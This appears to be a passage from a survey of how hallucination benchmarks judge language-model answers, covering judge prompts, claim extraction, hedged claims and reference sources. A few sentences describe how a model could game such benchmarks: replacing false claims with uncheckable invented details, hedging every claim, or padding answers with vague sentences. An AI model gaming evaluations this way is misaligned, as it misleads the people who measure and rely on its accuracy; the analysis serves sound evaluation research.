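| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

GPT-5.4's labels changed the most between the two prompts. The annotator found no hallucination in 166 of Llama-3-8B's answers, and GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of these with the faithfulness prompt but only 20 with the factual correctness prompt. With the faithfulness prompt, it also flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, so the label is almost useless for telling those answers apart. Claude Opus 4.7's labels barely changed, because they already agreed well with the annotator's.

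Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a capable judge will not necessarily apply the intended rule, but they do not settle why the two models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 may not have followed the faithfulness prompt, which told judges to count unsupported claims and ignore what they knew. GPT-5.4 appears to have followed it, in which case its low κ would reflect the instruction rather than its ability as a judge. Human labels made under the faithfulness rule would show which model followed the prompt more closely, but Valjakka and colleagues did not collect any.

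The factual correctness prompt also led judges to miss more hallucinations. GPT-5.4 missed 13 in Llama-3-8B's answers, up from one, and GPT-5-mini missed 21, up from three. Llama-3-8B, as a judge, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers from Mistral-7B. It had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could apply the rule when the facts were easy. A plausible explanation is that it lacked the factual knowledge for harder cases. A judge can apply the faithfulness rule by comparing two texts, but to apply the factual correctness rule it needs prior knowledge or a way to check whether an added detail is true.

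Valjakka and colleagues also tried a program that applies the faithfulness rule almost literally, a version of the language model T5-11B trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the estimated probability that it followed from the gold answer was below 0.5. The program flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted, and κ was between 0.03 and 0.05. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best threshold, κ reached only 0.22 to 0.40.

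ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, did somewhat better, but only with very low thresholds. The thresholds that best matched the annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 that earlier studies had used, probably because a correct answer of several sentences shares few of its words with a gold answer of one or two words. At the low thresholds, most of the errors on answers from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were missed hallucinations.

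The factual correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so the gains in the table might have come from clearer instructions rather than the change of rule. Valjakka and colleagues checked this by writing a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual correctness prompt. They ran all four prompts on the 900 answers with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and obtained these values of κ:

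| Rule | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the rule raised agreement considerably for both kinds of prompt. Adding structure to the prompt made little difference under factual correctness and reduced agreement under faithfulness, perhaps because the judge then applied the faithfulness rule more thoroughly.

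To test whether added material was the cause, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding a word. People who could not see the judge's labels checked the shortened answers and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9 percent of the original answers and 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. One answer it stopped flagging had correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

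This is good evidence that additions cause many of the wrong labels, though the 23.2 percent that remained must have another cause. Some of the deleted text, such as a model's remarks about being an AI, was not a factual addition. Shortening the answers may also have helped the judge for reasons unrelated to true additions. Even with the factual correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

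The study covers only English questions with short gold answers, and the three models that wrote the answers are small. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them answers to TruthfulQA, and the judges agreed less with the annotator on the cut-off answers. One person's labels served as the truth, and Valjakka and colleagues did not record how often this annotator looked beyond the gold answer. If the annotator sometimes accepted an addition without checking it, some of the judges' apparent false alarms were correct.

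### Whether unsupported claims should count

Valjakka and colleagues object to applying the faithfulness rule to open questions, where the user has supplied nothing for the answer to be faithful to. They do not object to it when a model has to summarise a document or answer from one.

Norman and colleagues use a stricter definition. It covers false statements, incoherent statements, and any unhedged statement that an expert considers unverified. They call a statement unverified if it cites no source or cites one that cannot settle the matter. If a user asks who may vote in California and the model answers without a source, the answer is a hallucination under this definition even if it is correct.

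Other papers also count unsupported claims as hallucinations. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes hallucination as content "without reliable supporting evidence", and *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) lists six earlier works that define it as nonsensical or unverifiable content. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images, and count any factual claim that annotators cannot verify from the image as a hallucination. But a benchmark may not follow its own definition. *HalluScore* (2026) defines hallucination as generating "an unsupported real-world fact", but its annotators assign the label "factual hallucination" to answers that contradict verified sources.

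One reason to count unsupported claims is that users often can't check them. People tend to ask about things they don't know, and a true statement without a source looks the same to them as a false one. Norman and colleagues add that fluent text makes readers less careful, so they may not try to check.

But a rule about sources can penalise experts, as Norman and colleagues found in a case study. They collected answers to 64 questions about medicine and voting procedures from experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and scored them with an automatic program. The physician's answers received a considerably higher hallucination score than the model's. The physician's answers made many more factual claims and cited nothing, and when pressed to name a source, the physician said "med school". The model's answers, by contrast, often referred to recognised conditions and treatments.

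Norman and colleagues say that the physician's answers obviously did not carry a greater risk of hallucination, and blame the metrics. Their definition is also a problem, because it would count the physician's statements as hallucinations if "unverified" means "uncited". If the expert's judgement decides what is unverified, the definition would differ from factual correctness mainly on claims that even the expert can't settle, since an expert would hardly call a claim unverified when they know it is true.

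Unsupported claims matter because invented details are often impossible to refute. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a method for checking claims in long answers against web search results. Human annotators using such results could not reach a verdict on 42.2 percent of the items they labelled. A closer look at 15 of these cases found two claims too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who found Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The full web page confirmed one claim, and further searching on the other twelve turned up only weak evidence against one of them.

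*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports a manual review of 983 news articles written by language models. About 0.75 percent contained a claim that contradicted known facts, and another 2.25 percent contained suspicious details that public sources could neither confirm nor contradict, such as people or scientific studies that may not exist. A benchmark that counted only false claims would miss three-quarters of these flagged articles. It would also give developers a bad incentive, because a model could improve its score by replacing false claims with invented details that can't be checked.

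Some unsupported details may be true, so a labeller who calls them errors is guessing too. This is a fair reason not to call them false, but a weaker reason to ignore them, particularly in a news article. If a model names a witness nobody can find, it probably made the witness up.

Another argument for the strict rule is that a correct claim may still be a guess. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes judging whether a response was appropriate given the information available, not only whether it was correct. To identify guesses, the study controls what the model can know. Some of its questions ask for a value that the supplied document does not contain, and a model that gives one anyway has made it up. This works well for questions built for the purpose, but it doesn't show that unsupported claims in ordinary answers are guesses, because the model may have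 learned them in training.

The main argument against counting unsupported claims as hallucinations is that it penalizes true additions. The seriousness of this problem depends on how often unsupported claims are false. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, they usually were, so the faithfulness rule worked reasonably well as a warning of factual errors.

The entailment program worked very badly on the 900 answers. It flagged 863 of them, and the annotator had found a hallucination in 46 percent of those, compared with 45 percent of all 900. A flag was therefore almost no help in judging whether an answer was true. The summaries came from older systems and had a whole news article as their reference, while the answers had a gold answer that was often only a word or two long. A claim's absence from a long article about the same event is some evidence against it, but its absence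 from a one-word gold answer such as "Melbourne" is not.

Even a longer reference can omit true information. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical students compared 100 summaries written by doctors with each patient's hospital notes and marked whatever the notes did not support. According to the paper, these "hallucinations" are common in practice and usually not errors. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, or that is in another part of the record.

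A larger reference would help, but the result then depends on how well the checker uses it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the comments the tool had retrieved. MiniCheck, a specialised checking program, found 28.8 percent of the claims unsupported, while a language model acting as judge found 11.0 percent unsupported. Only 8.7 percent of the claims were unsupported according to both. Both found the highest rate among claims about finance, so comparisons between topics may be more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

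Under some of the stricter definitions, a model can avoid the penalty by expressing uncertainty. Norman and colleagues exempt statements with qualifying language, and Mickus and colleagues do not count expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". The guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) class a wrong answer that admits uncertainty as an error rather than a hallucination. These exemptions suit the story about the sketch on the train, which a model should not present as fact. They work poorly for the repainting of the bridge, because council records confirm the date and a hedge would make a correct answer less useful.

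Labeling the cases separately makes more sense. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, has a "benign" label for content that is clearly missing from the passage but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asks the judge two questions. The first is whether reliable evidence shows that any claim in the answer is false; merely unsupported claims do not count. The second is whether the answer contains a fabrication, which includes any claim that available reliable sources cannot verify.

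In the bridge example, the opening date and the crowd figure would count as contradictions, the sketch on the train as a fabrication, and the repainting as neither. Annotators would still disagree about cases like Shakira's citizenship, as *HoVer* warned. But a benchmark that records the two verdicts separately can combine them later, while splitting a single "not supported" label would require checking the claims again.

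## Which statements in an answer can be checked

A checker needs a list of the claims in a long answer before it can label them. Most automatic checkers use a language model to split the answer into short claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, and drop statements that nobody could check. Two checkers that would label every claim the same way can still give the same answer different scores if their lists differ.

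### FActScore and atomic facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of marking long answers in *FActScore*. They objected to giving a whole answer a single label because long answers usually mix true and false statements. Sentences written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In one example, the source supports 66.7 percent of the facts in one answer and 10 percent in another, but both score zero under a rule that requires every fact to be supported.

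For an answer y, a list A(y) of its atomic facts and a knowledge source C, they define:

f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all its responses except refusals. Stating fewer facts does not in itself lower the score.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the facts in each biography, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then compared the facts with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the facts in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

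The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined were subjective. One was a prediction that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters, which closely followed a journalist's tribute quoted on Wikipedia. Such praise lowered the score as much as a wrong date would, even though it is not a factual error.

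Min and colleagues say that FActScore does not suit nuanced, open-ended or debatable material. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to 400 questions about chemistry, physics, biology and geography. But those subjects are also full of specific facts, so the extension does not help much with advice or policy analysis.

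### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

FActScore does not replace pronouns in the claims it extracts. *VERISCORE* gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore can still check this claim because it compares every claim with the Wikipedia article about the person, but a web search for the same words could return results about almost any actor. Similarly, "It opened in 1934" is useless as a search query unless "the Harrow Street Bridge" replaces "it".

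*VERISCORE* rewrites the claims as it extracts them. A language model processes the answer one sentence at a time, using the question, up to three earlier sentences and the next sentence to replace pronouns and vague descriptions with names.

Deciding how much context a claim needs is hard. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. A checker might mark the extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" as false after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare, even though the claim looks complete and the original sentence is correct. In another of their examples, a sentence calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", but the extracted claim is only that people have described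 Miller as an architect. A checker might find a building designer called Miller and mark the claim as supported.

To measure this, they took the claims produced by four extraction methods, wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13.0 percent of claims, depending on the method. Missing context may not explain all of these differences, because two searches can return different pages and the model that reads them can make mistakes.

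Rewriting can also hide an error. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of an answer that is wrong about Flaherty's birth. If the splitting model writes the correct date, 18 December 1949, the checker will find support for it and credit the answer with a fact it got wrong. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends removing any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support. This precaution is worthwhile because, in Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, about one in nine claims from the least faithful method did not follow from the answer, compared with about one in a hundred from the best two.

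### Dropping what nobody could check

SAFE, an earlier method that checks claims with Google searches, extracts claims from nearly everything in an answer. *VERISCORE* lists examples such as "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". A checker would presumably mark the first two as unsupported and the third as supported, but none of these labels would help measure the model's accuracy.

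*VERISCORE* extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, including any time and place needed to identify it. For example, the founding of Nvidia in 1993 is an event, and a town's location in a particular county is a state. It excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions.

Three raters compared the resulting lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. They had been told to favour the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result shows that the filter separates the two as intended, but doesn't show whether it makes the final scores more accurate. The comparison also left out SAFE's own step for discarding irrelevant claims.

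The number of verifiable claims per sentence varies with the task. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books had 2.31, while its short stories had 0.03. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the method as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### What "verifiable" means

Metropolitansky and Larson count a statement as verifiable if it can be "objectively verified as true or false based on empirical evidence or reality". It must also be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. They told annotators not to consider whether such evidence exists. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of *VERISCORE*, instead describes verifiable claims as ones that could be verified using reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. This is a narrower test, because many true statements have never appeared in a reliable source.

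No evidence could settle whether a bridge is beautiful. Other statements could be verified, but not with the tools a particular evaluator is using. Of the undecided claims rechecked for *VERISCORE*, a full web page confirmed only one, about "Google Angular", a software framework. The annotators had left it undecided because they saw only short extracts from search results, which did not mention that Google maintains the framework.

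The following invented statements about the Harrow Street Bridge illustrate the difficulties. The last is claim 6 from the original example.

| Kind of statement | Example | Could any evidence settle it? | Could a labeller with a search engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | It is the prettiest bridge in town. | No | No |
| Advice | Visitors should cross it at sunset. | No | No |
| Prediction | It will close before 2040. | Yes, by 2040 | Not yet |
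| Vague quantity | Many people attended the opening. | Only if people agree what "many" means | Only on the same condition |
| Fiction | A ghost lives under it (in a story the user requested). | It is not a claim about the real bridge | No |
| Private fact | Quill's grandson keeps the drawings at home. | Yes, he could show them | Probably not |
| Inference | It was 57 years old when workers repainted it. | Yes | Yes, by subtracting 1931 from 1988 |
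| Claim 6 | Quill first sketched it on a train. | Yes, if a record had survived | No |

Some of the categories in the table overlap. Advice often contains a factual claim, as in "cross it at sunset, when the lamps come on". A story can include true statements about a real city, and a statement about the plot of a published novel is easy to check.

Inferences also vary in whether they can be checked. The bridge's age follows from two dates, so a labeller can check it even if no source states it. "The repainting shows that the council was proud of the bridge" is an interpretation, and Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines class such remarks as unverifiable. When a sentence mixes fact and interpretation, their annotators look for the factual part. For example, "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" contains the checkable claim that John is the CEO of Company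 X.

Claim 6 belongs on the list of claims, even though no labeller can now settle it. Quill either sketched the bridge on a train or did not, and a diary could have shown which. The claim passes the filter under Metropolitansky and Larson's definition, and the checker then finds no evidence and marks it as unsupported. A filter that dropped every claim that seemed unlikely to have evidence would remove many of the invented details that a hallucination benchmark is supposed to catch.

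People can apply the definition fairly consistently after some practice. Three annotators decided which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a verifiable claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.44 when they first practised but had reached 0.72 by the last round. It was 0.86 on sentences where both assigned annotators felt confident.

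### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson also built an extraction method, Claimify, which leaves out sentences whose meaning it cannot establish. It works in three stages:

1. Selection removes unverifiable material. A sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" loses the words "mind blowing" but keeps the figure.
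2. Disambiguation looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows more than one reading. If the question and the surrounding sentences would lead most readers to the same reading, Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it drops the sentence.
3. Decomposition splits what remains into claims that stand alone. Square brackets mark words that Claimify has inferred from the context.

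One of the Claimify paper's examples for the second stage is a sentence stating that AI has improved "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or that it advanced renewable energy at Company A and sustainable agriculture at Company B. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, Claimify uses the second reading. If the context says only that both are "environmental pioneers", it extracts no claims from the sentence.

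Dropping a sentence because it is ambiguous is a reasonable precaution, since a checker that guesses the wrong reading may mark the model wrong for a claim it never made. But this also discards any clear parts of the sentence. Claimify dropped a sentence that attributed several statements about solar power to CNN, partly because it was unclear whether CNN had made all of them. The sentence included the claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, which could have been checked regardless of who made it.

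Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same Copilot answers, all using the language model GPT-4o. One method, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in a single step. The last two columns below show how much of the verifiable content each method covered and how much of the unverifiable content it avoided stating explicitly.

| Method | Claims extracted | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content avoided |
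|---|---|---|---|
| *VERISCORE* | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 92.2% | 19.5% |

*VERISCORE* produced the list with the least unverifiable content, but it left out nearly half of the verifiable content. The comparison somewhat favours Claimify, because GPT-4o used Claimify's definition to sort the content into verifiable and unverifiable, but the differences in the last column are too large for this to explain them fully. SAFE and DnD also lacked proper instructions for leaving out unverifiable content.

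### Hedged claims

Suppose a model writes "The bridge probably opened in 1934", but it opened in 1931. Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on how the benchmark treats "probably".

Some guidelines excuse a false claim if the answer hedges it. They include those of Mickus and colleagues and of one dataset in *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. This rewards a model for expressing uncertainty, but it also rewards a model that adds "probably" to every claim, including claims it reliably gets right.

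The competition uses a second dataset, HalluTruthQA, whose guidelines have no such exception. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading claim. Two of the competition's four subtasks combine the datasets, so a program could learn from conflicting labels for hedged errors.

A checker can also delete the hedge and look up "The bridge opened in 1934". A model that splits answers into separate claims may do this by accident when it shortens a sentence. The claim is then false, and the hedged answer scores no better than a confident one. If developers trained a model against such a benchmark, they would not be rewarding it for expressing doubt.

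Other checkers drop some hedged sentences. Claimify rejected "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" as speculation, and the instructions for *VERISCORE* exclude hypotheticals. This makes sense for remarks about what a technology might do one day. But the same rule would discard the date in the bridge example, which anyone could look up, and a model could keep its riskiest claims from being checked by hedging them.

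A more exact approach is to treat "X is likely" as a different claim from "X". On this view, the true opening date does not by itself refute "probably 1934", because the model's training data may have supported that estimate. But the labeller then has to decide which evidence to judge "probably" against. The reference sentence shows that 1934 is not likely, but a faulty local history in the training data could have made it a reasonable estimate.

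Annotators may interpret the same words differently when they have no instructions on how to read them. One claim in the study behind *VERISCORE* was that the traits people can choose for a child include eye colour and intelligence. A search result said that parents "could" in theory select embryos for eye colour. Two annotators labelled the claim supported, but the third considered it inconclusive because the sources described what might be possible, not what people can actually do.

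Treating the hedge as part of the claim rewards a model for using words like "probably" accurately. To measure that accuracy, a benchmark needs enough hedged claims to compare how often those marked "probably" and those marked "possibly" are true. For a single answer, the most informative record would give the verdict on the date and note separately that the model hedged it. Benchmark designers could then apply whichever rule they preferred. This works only if the splitting step preserves the hedge. *ElementCheck* preserves it by always giving the verifier the complete sentence.

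### How much splitting changes the score

Consider the sentence "The Harrow Street Bridge, a steel arch bridge designed by Ada Quill, opened in 1934." Only the year is wrong. A checker could split the sentence into two claims:

- The Harrow Street Bridge is a steel arch bridge designed by Ada Quill.
- The Harrow Street Bridge opened in 1934.

Half of these claims are false. Another checker could split it into four:

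- The Harrow Street Bridge is made of steel.
- The Harrow Street Bridge is an arch bridge.
- Ada Quill designed the Harrow Street Bridge.
- The Harrow Street Bridge opened in 1934.

Now the share is a quarter, though both lists are accurate and complete and contain the same error. If the error had been in the design rather than the date, splitting the claims more finely could have isolated it. If several details of the design had been wrong, finer splitting could have turned one false claim into several.

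Splitting a statement into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also claims that California implemented a ban and that California exists. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. With overlapping claims like these, a model that gets the basic fact right receives credit for it several times.

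*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the same set of biographies. The methods produced different numbers of claims and different FActScores. According to the paper, a method that produces higher scores does not necessarily split the text better.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared methods by how well the final verdicts matched human labels, averaging the results over six test settings. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported text.

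| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| *VERISCORE*'s instructions | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.14 | 71.75 |

The first two rows use the same language model, so the instructions account for the gap of about four points. The third row uses a version of that model trained partly on whether its claims led the verifier to the right verdict. It produced almost as many claims as the model in the second row, which suggests that the wording and choice of claims matter as well as their number. Splitting too little did not work well either. DyDecomp, which averaged only 1.66 claims, scored 5.84 points below the trained model, but it used different language models, so the comparison is less direct.

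Finer splitting can hurt because it gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. In the tests on single sentences, a sentence counted as supported only if the verifier accepted every claim in it. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3 percent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 9 percent of true sentences that contain three claims and about 28 percent of those that contain eleven. The two sets of instructions produced roughly these numbers of claims, three and eleven, from single sentences in ChatGPT's biographies. Macro-F1 on those sentences was 82.76 with *VERISCORE*'s instructions and 73.68 with FActScore's.

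Some sentences also lose meaning when they are split into separate claims. *VERISCORE* gives the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

*ElementCheck* deals with this by checking simple sentences whole. It graphs the people, things and dates in a sentence and links any two that the sentence connects through a checkable fact. If the graph has separate pieces, or two items are more than three links apart, it checks the connections individually. But small units still help locate errors. Bouchard and colleagues, who looked for hallucinations by asking models the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, generally got better results from scoring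 claims than from scoring sentences.

### Vague answers

A filter makes the list of claims fairer, but it also lets vague sentences go unchecked. A newspaper archive shows that a model is wrong if it writes that 5,000 people attended the bridge's opening, but a filter will probably discard as opinion a sentence calling the opening a memorable occasion for the whole town. A model that surrounds one safe fact with such sentences can score 100 percent even though the reader learns hardly anything.

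Other exclusions leave similar gaps. Because *VERISCORE* ignores personal experiences, a model could invent a friend who crossed the bridge on opening day without affecting its score. Advice can do more damage than an invented story like this. A filter may drop "Take two of these tablets every hour" because it is neither true nor false, but a wrong dose could badly hurt someone.

*VERISCORE* partly compensates by lowering the score of answers with few supported claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting a model's FActScore together with its average number of facts per answer and the share of prompts it declines. Benchmarks that filter out sentences could also report how many they dropped and why. If a new model's hallucination rate fell from 10 to 5 percent while the share of dropped sentences rose from 20 to 50 percent, vaguer writing might explain most of the improvement.

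## What serves as the reference

A checker needs a reference to compare each claim with. To check an answer about the Harrow Street Bridge, a benchmark could use the gold answer "1931", a document supplied with the question, an encyclopedia article, Google results, the full text of the council's records or the opinion of a local historian. The checker would probably reach the same verdict on the opening date with any of these. Its verdicts on the repainting and the crowd would differ from one reference to another, because only some of them cover those subjects.

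### Short gold answers

A gold answer can be used to check whether the direct answer to a question is right, but little else. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are quick to mark. The paper acknowledges that SimpleQA leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also becomes more accurate in long ones.

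Models often give long answers even to short questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about who governed Assam from February to May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950, a year later than the question implies. The original grader, a language model, marked such answers inconsistently. Haas and colleagues instructed it to consider only the direct answer and ignore additions that do not contradict the gold answer. This suits a test of what a model remembers, but a model could add invented details to every correct answer without losing marks.

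Gold answers can also be wrong. Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, though most of the questions they removed were not faulty. Many were near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), and others relied on websites that restrict how AI companies use their pages. When 1,218 questions remained, they checked for conflicting sources. Using models with web search and the links that came with the questions, they removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer in the sources. They then removed 44 numerical questions for which the sources did not agree with the gold answer to within 5 percent.

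Together, these are about 12 percent of the 1,218 questions. SimpleQA's makers had estimated an error rate of about 3 percent, according to *HalluHard*. The two figures measure different things, since a gold answer can be right even if another source contradicts it. The earlier filtering also probably raised the 12 percent figure. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they favoured ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A good model will tend to be marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong, so this rule would have kept a disproportionate number of questions with wrong gold answers.

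Some gold answers were correct but too exact. A model was asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and answered 2,111,532. The gold answer was 2,111,578, and the original grader marked the model wrong. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges, roughly 1 percent either side for medium-sized numbers and 5 percent for very large ones, while small counts still had to match exactly. The ranges can also allow real errors. One model gave the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 103 kilometres, and the revised benchmark accepts this although its gold answer is 105.

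Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 percent when Haas and colleagues removed the conflicts and added the ranges. F1 combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted. Adding the ranges accounted for 1.9 points of the rise, although it removed no questions. After a last step that discarded easy questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 percent and led GPT-5, the second-best model, by 3.3 points. That lead was smaller than the 4.4 points the corrections had added to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

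Errors in gold answers matter more as models improve. *HalluHard* cites a score of 95.1 percent for GPT-5-thinking on the original SimpleQA with web search. If 3 percent of the gold answers are wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, wrong gold answers account for more than half of its apparent mistakes. These errors matter less when a model has to answer from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores on SimpleQA Verified of 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models made many more mistakes than wrong gold answers could explain.

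### Documents and encyclopedias

A supplied document can show whether a summary stays within it, but it often omits true information. The hospital notes did, which is why doctors' summaries appeared to contain hallucinations. *HalluHard* objects for a different reason: a test against a supplied document partly measures whether a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true detail from memory may have a good basis for it and have only ignored the instruction to use nothing but the document.

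An encyclopedia covers more subjects and is useful for confirming that an answer was available to the model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions with answers confirmed to be in Wikipedia. But Wikipedia is much less useful for showing that a claim is false, because it omits so much. Those omissions also made it a less reliable stand-in for training data in LongWiki.

*FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to write accurate long answers, gives some evidence about how much the choice of reference matters. To save money, the paper replaced Google with Wikipedia when running SAFE. Counts from the modified and original methods had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The paper concludes that the change had very little impact.

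That is somewhat too reassuring. A correlation shows whether the same answers tend to get high counts from both methods, and it could be perfect even if Wikipedia left twice as many claims unsupported. The correlation was lower for unsupported claims, which is unsurprising because both references may contain the evidence for a well-known fact, but whether a claim counts as unsupported depends on everything the reference leaves out. The test also used prompts from LongFact, whose topics are mostly well documented, so Wikipedia would probably be a poorer substitute for Google for checking claims about an obscure subject such as a minor bridge.

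### SAFE and search snippets

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, appeared in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Many later benchmarks use it or adapt it. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims that make sense on their own.
2. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.
3. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, looks at the results and writes another query in light of them, for five rounds in all.
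4. It considers the collected results and labels the claim supported or not supported.

The original version used GPT-3.5 and Serper, a service that returns Google results to programs. The LongFact score, F1@K, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a length that people prefer, so a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence. The label "not supported" covers both contradicted claims and claims that merely lack support.

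Google covers far more subjects and more recent events than a fixed encyclopedia. But Serper returns only snippets, the few lines that Google shows under each link, not the full pages. Suppose the council's record of the 1988 repainting is on page 40 of a scanned report. Google might find the report but show only its title and a sentence about parking. SAFE would then label a true claim unsupported, although anyone who opened the report could confirm it. Something similar happened to the claim about Google Angular in the *VERISCORE* study.

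Snippets can also make a false claim look true. A newspaper article might say "The organisers' boast that 5,000 people attended the opening was nonsense", and the snippet might include only "5,000 people attended the opening". *HalluHard* notes both dangers and argues that they are worst for technical claims, which may depend on a table, a footnote or an exact definition deep inside a document.

### HalluHard and the full text of sources

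*HalluHard* was designed to avoid this problem. It requires models to cite a source for each factual claim, and its judge then looks up the source and retrieves the text. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. The legal questions include some from past bar exams. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30. Each opening question has two follow-ups, so each conversation contains three answers.

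Outside programming, the judge decides whether each claim's cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports what the model attributed to it. The claim is a hallucination if either verdict is negative. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim failed the second check because, according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

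In each round of searching, the judge can fetch up to two web pages and one PDF. A program then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in total, so the judge may not read a whole document. It still gets far more text than a snippet, but it will miss a supporting sentence that the program doesn't select. If the judge cannot reach a verdict, the claim goes to another language model that can search the web itself.

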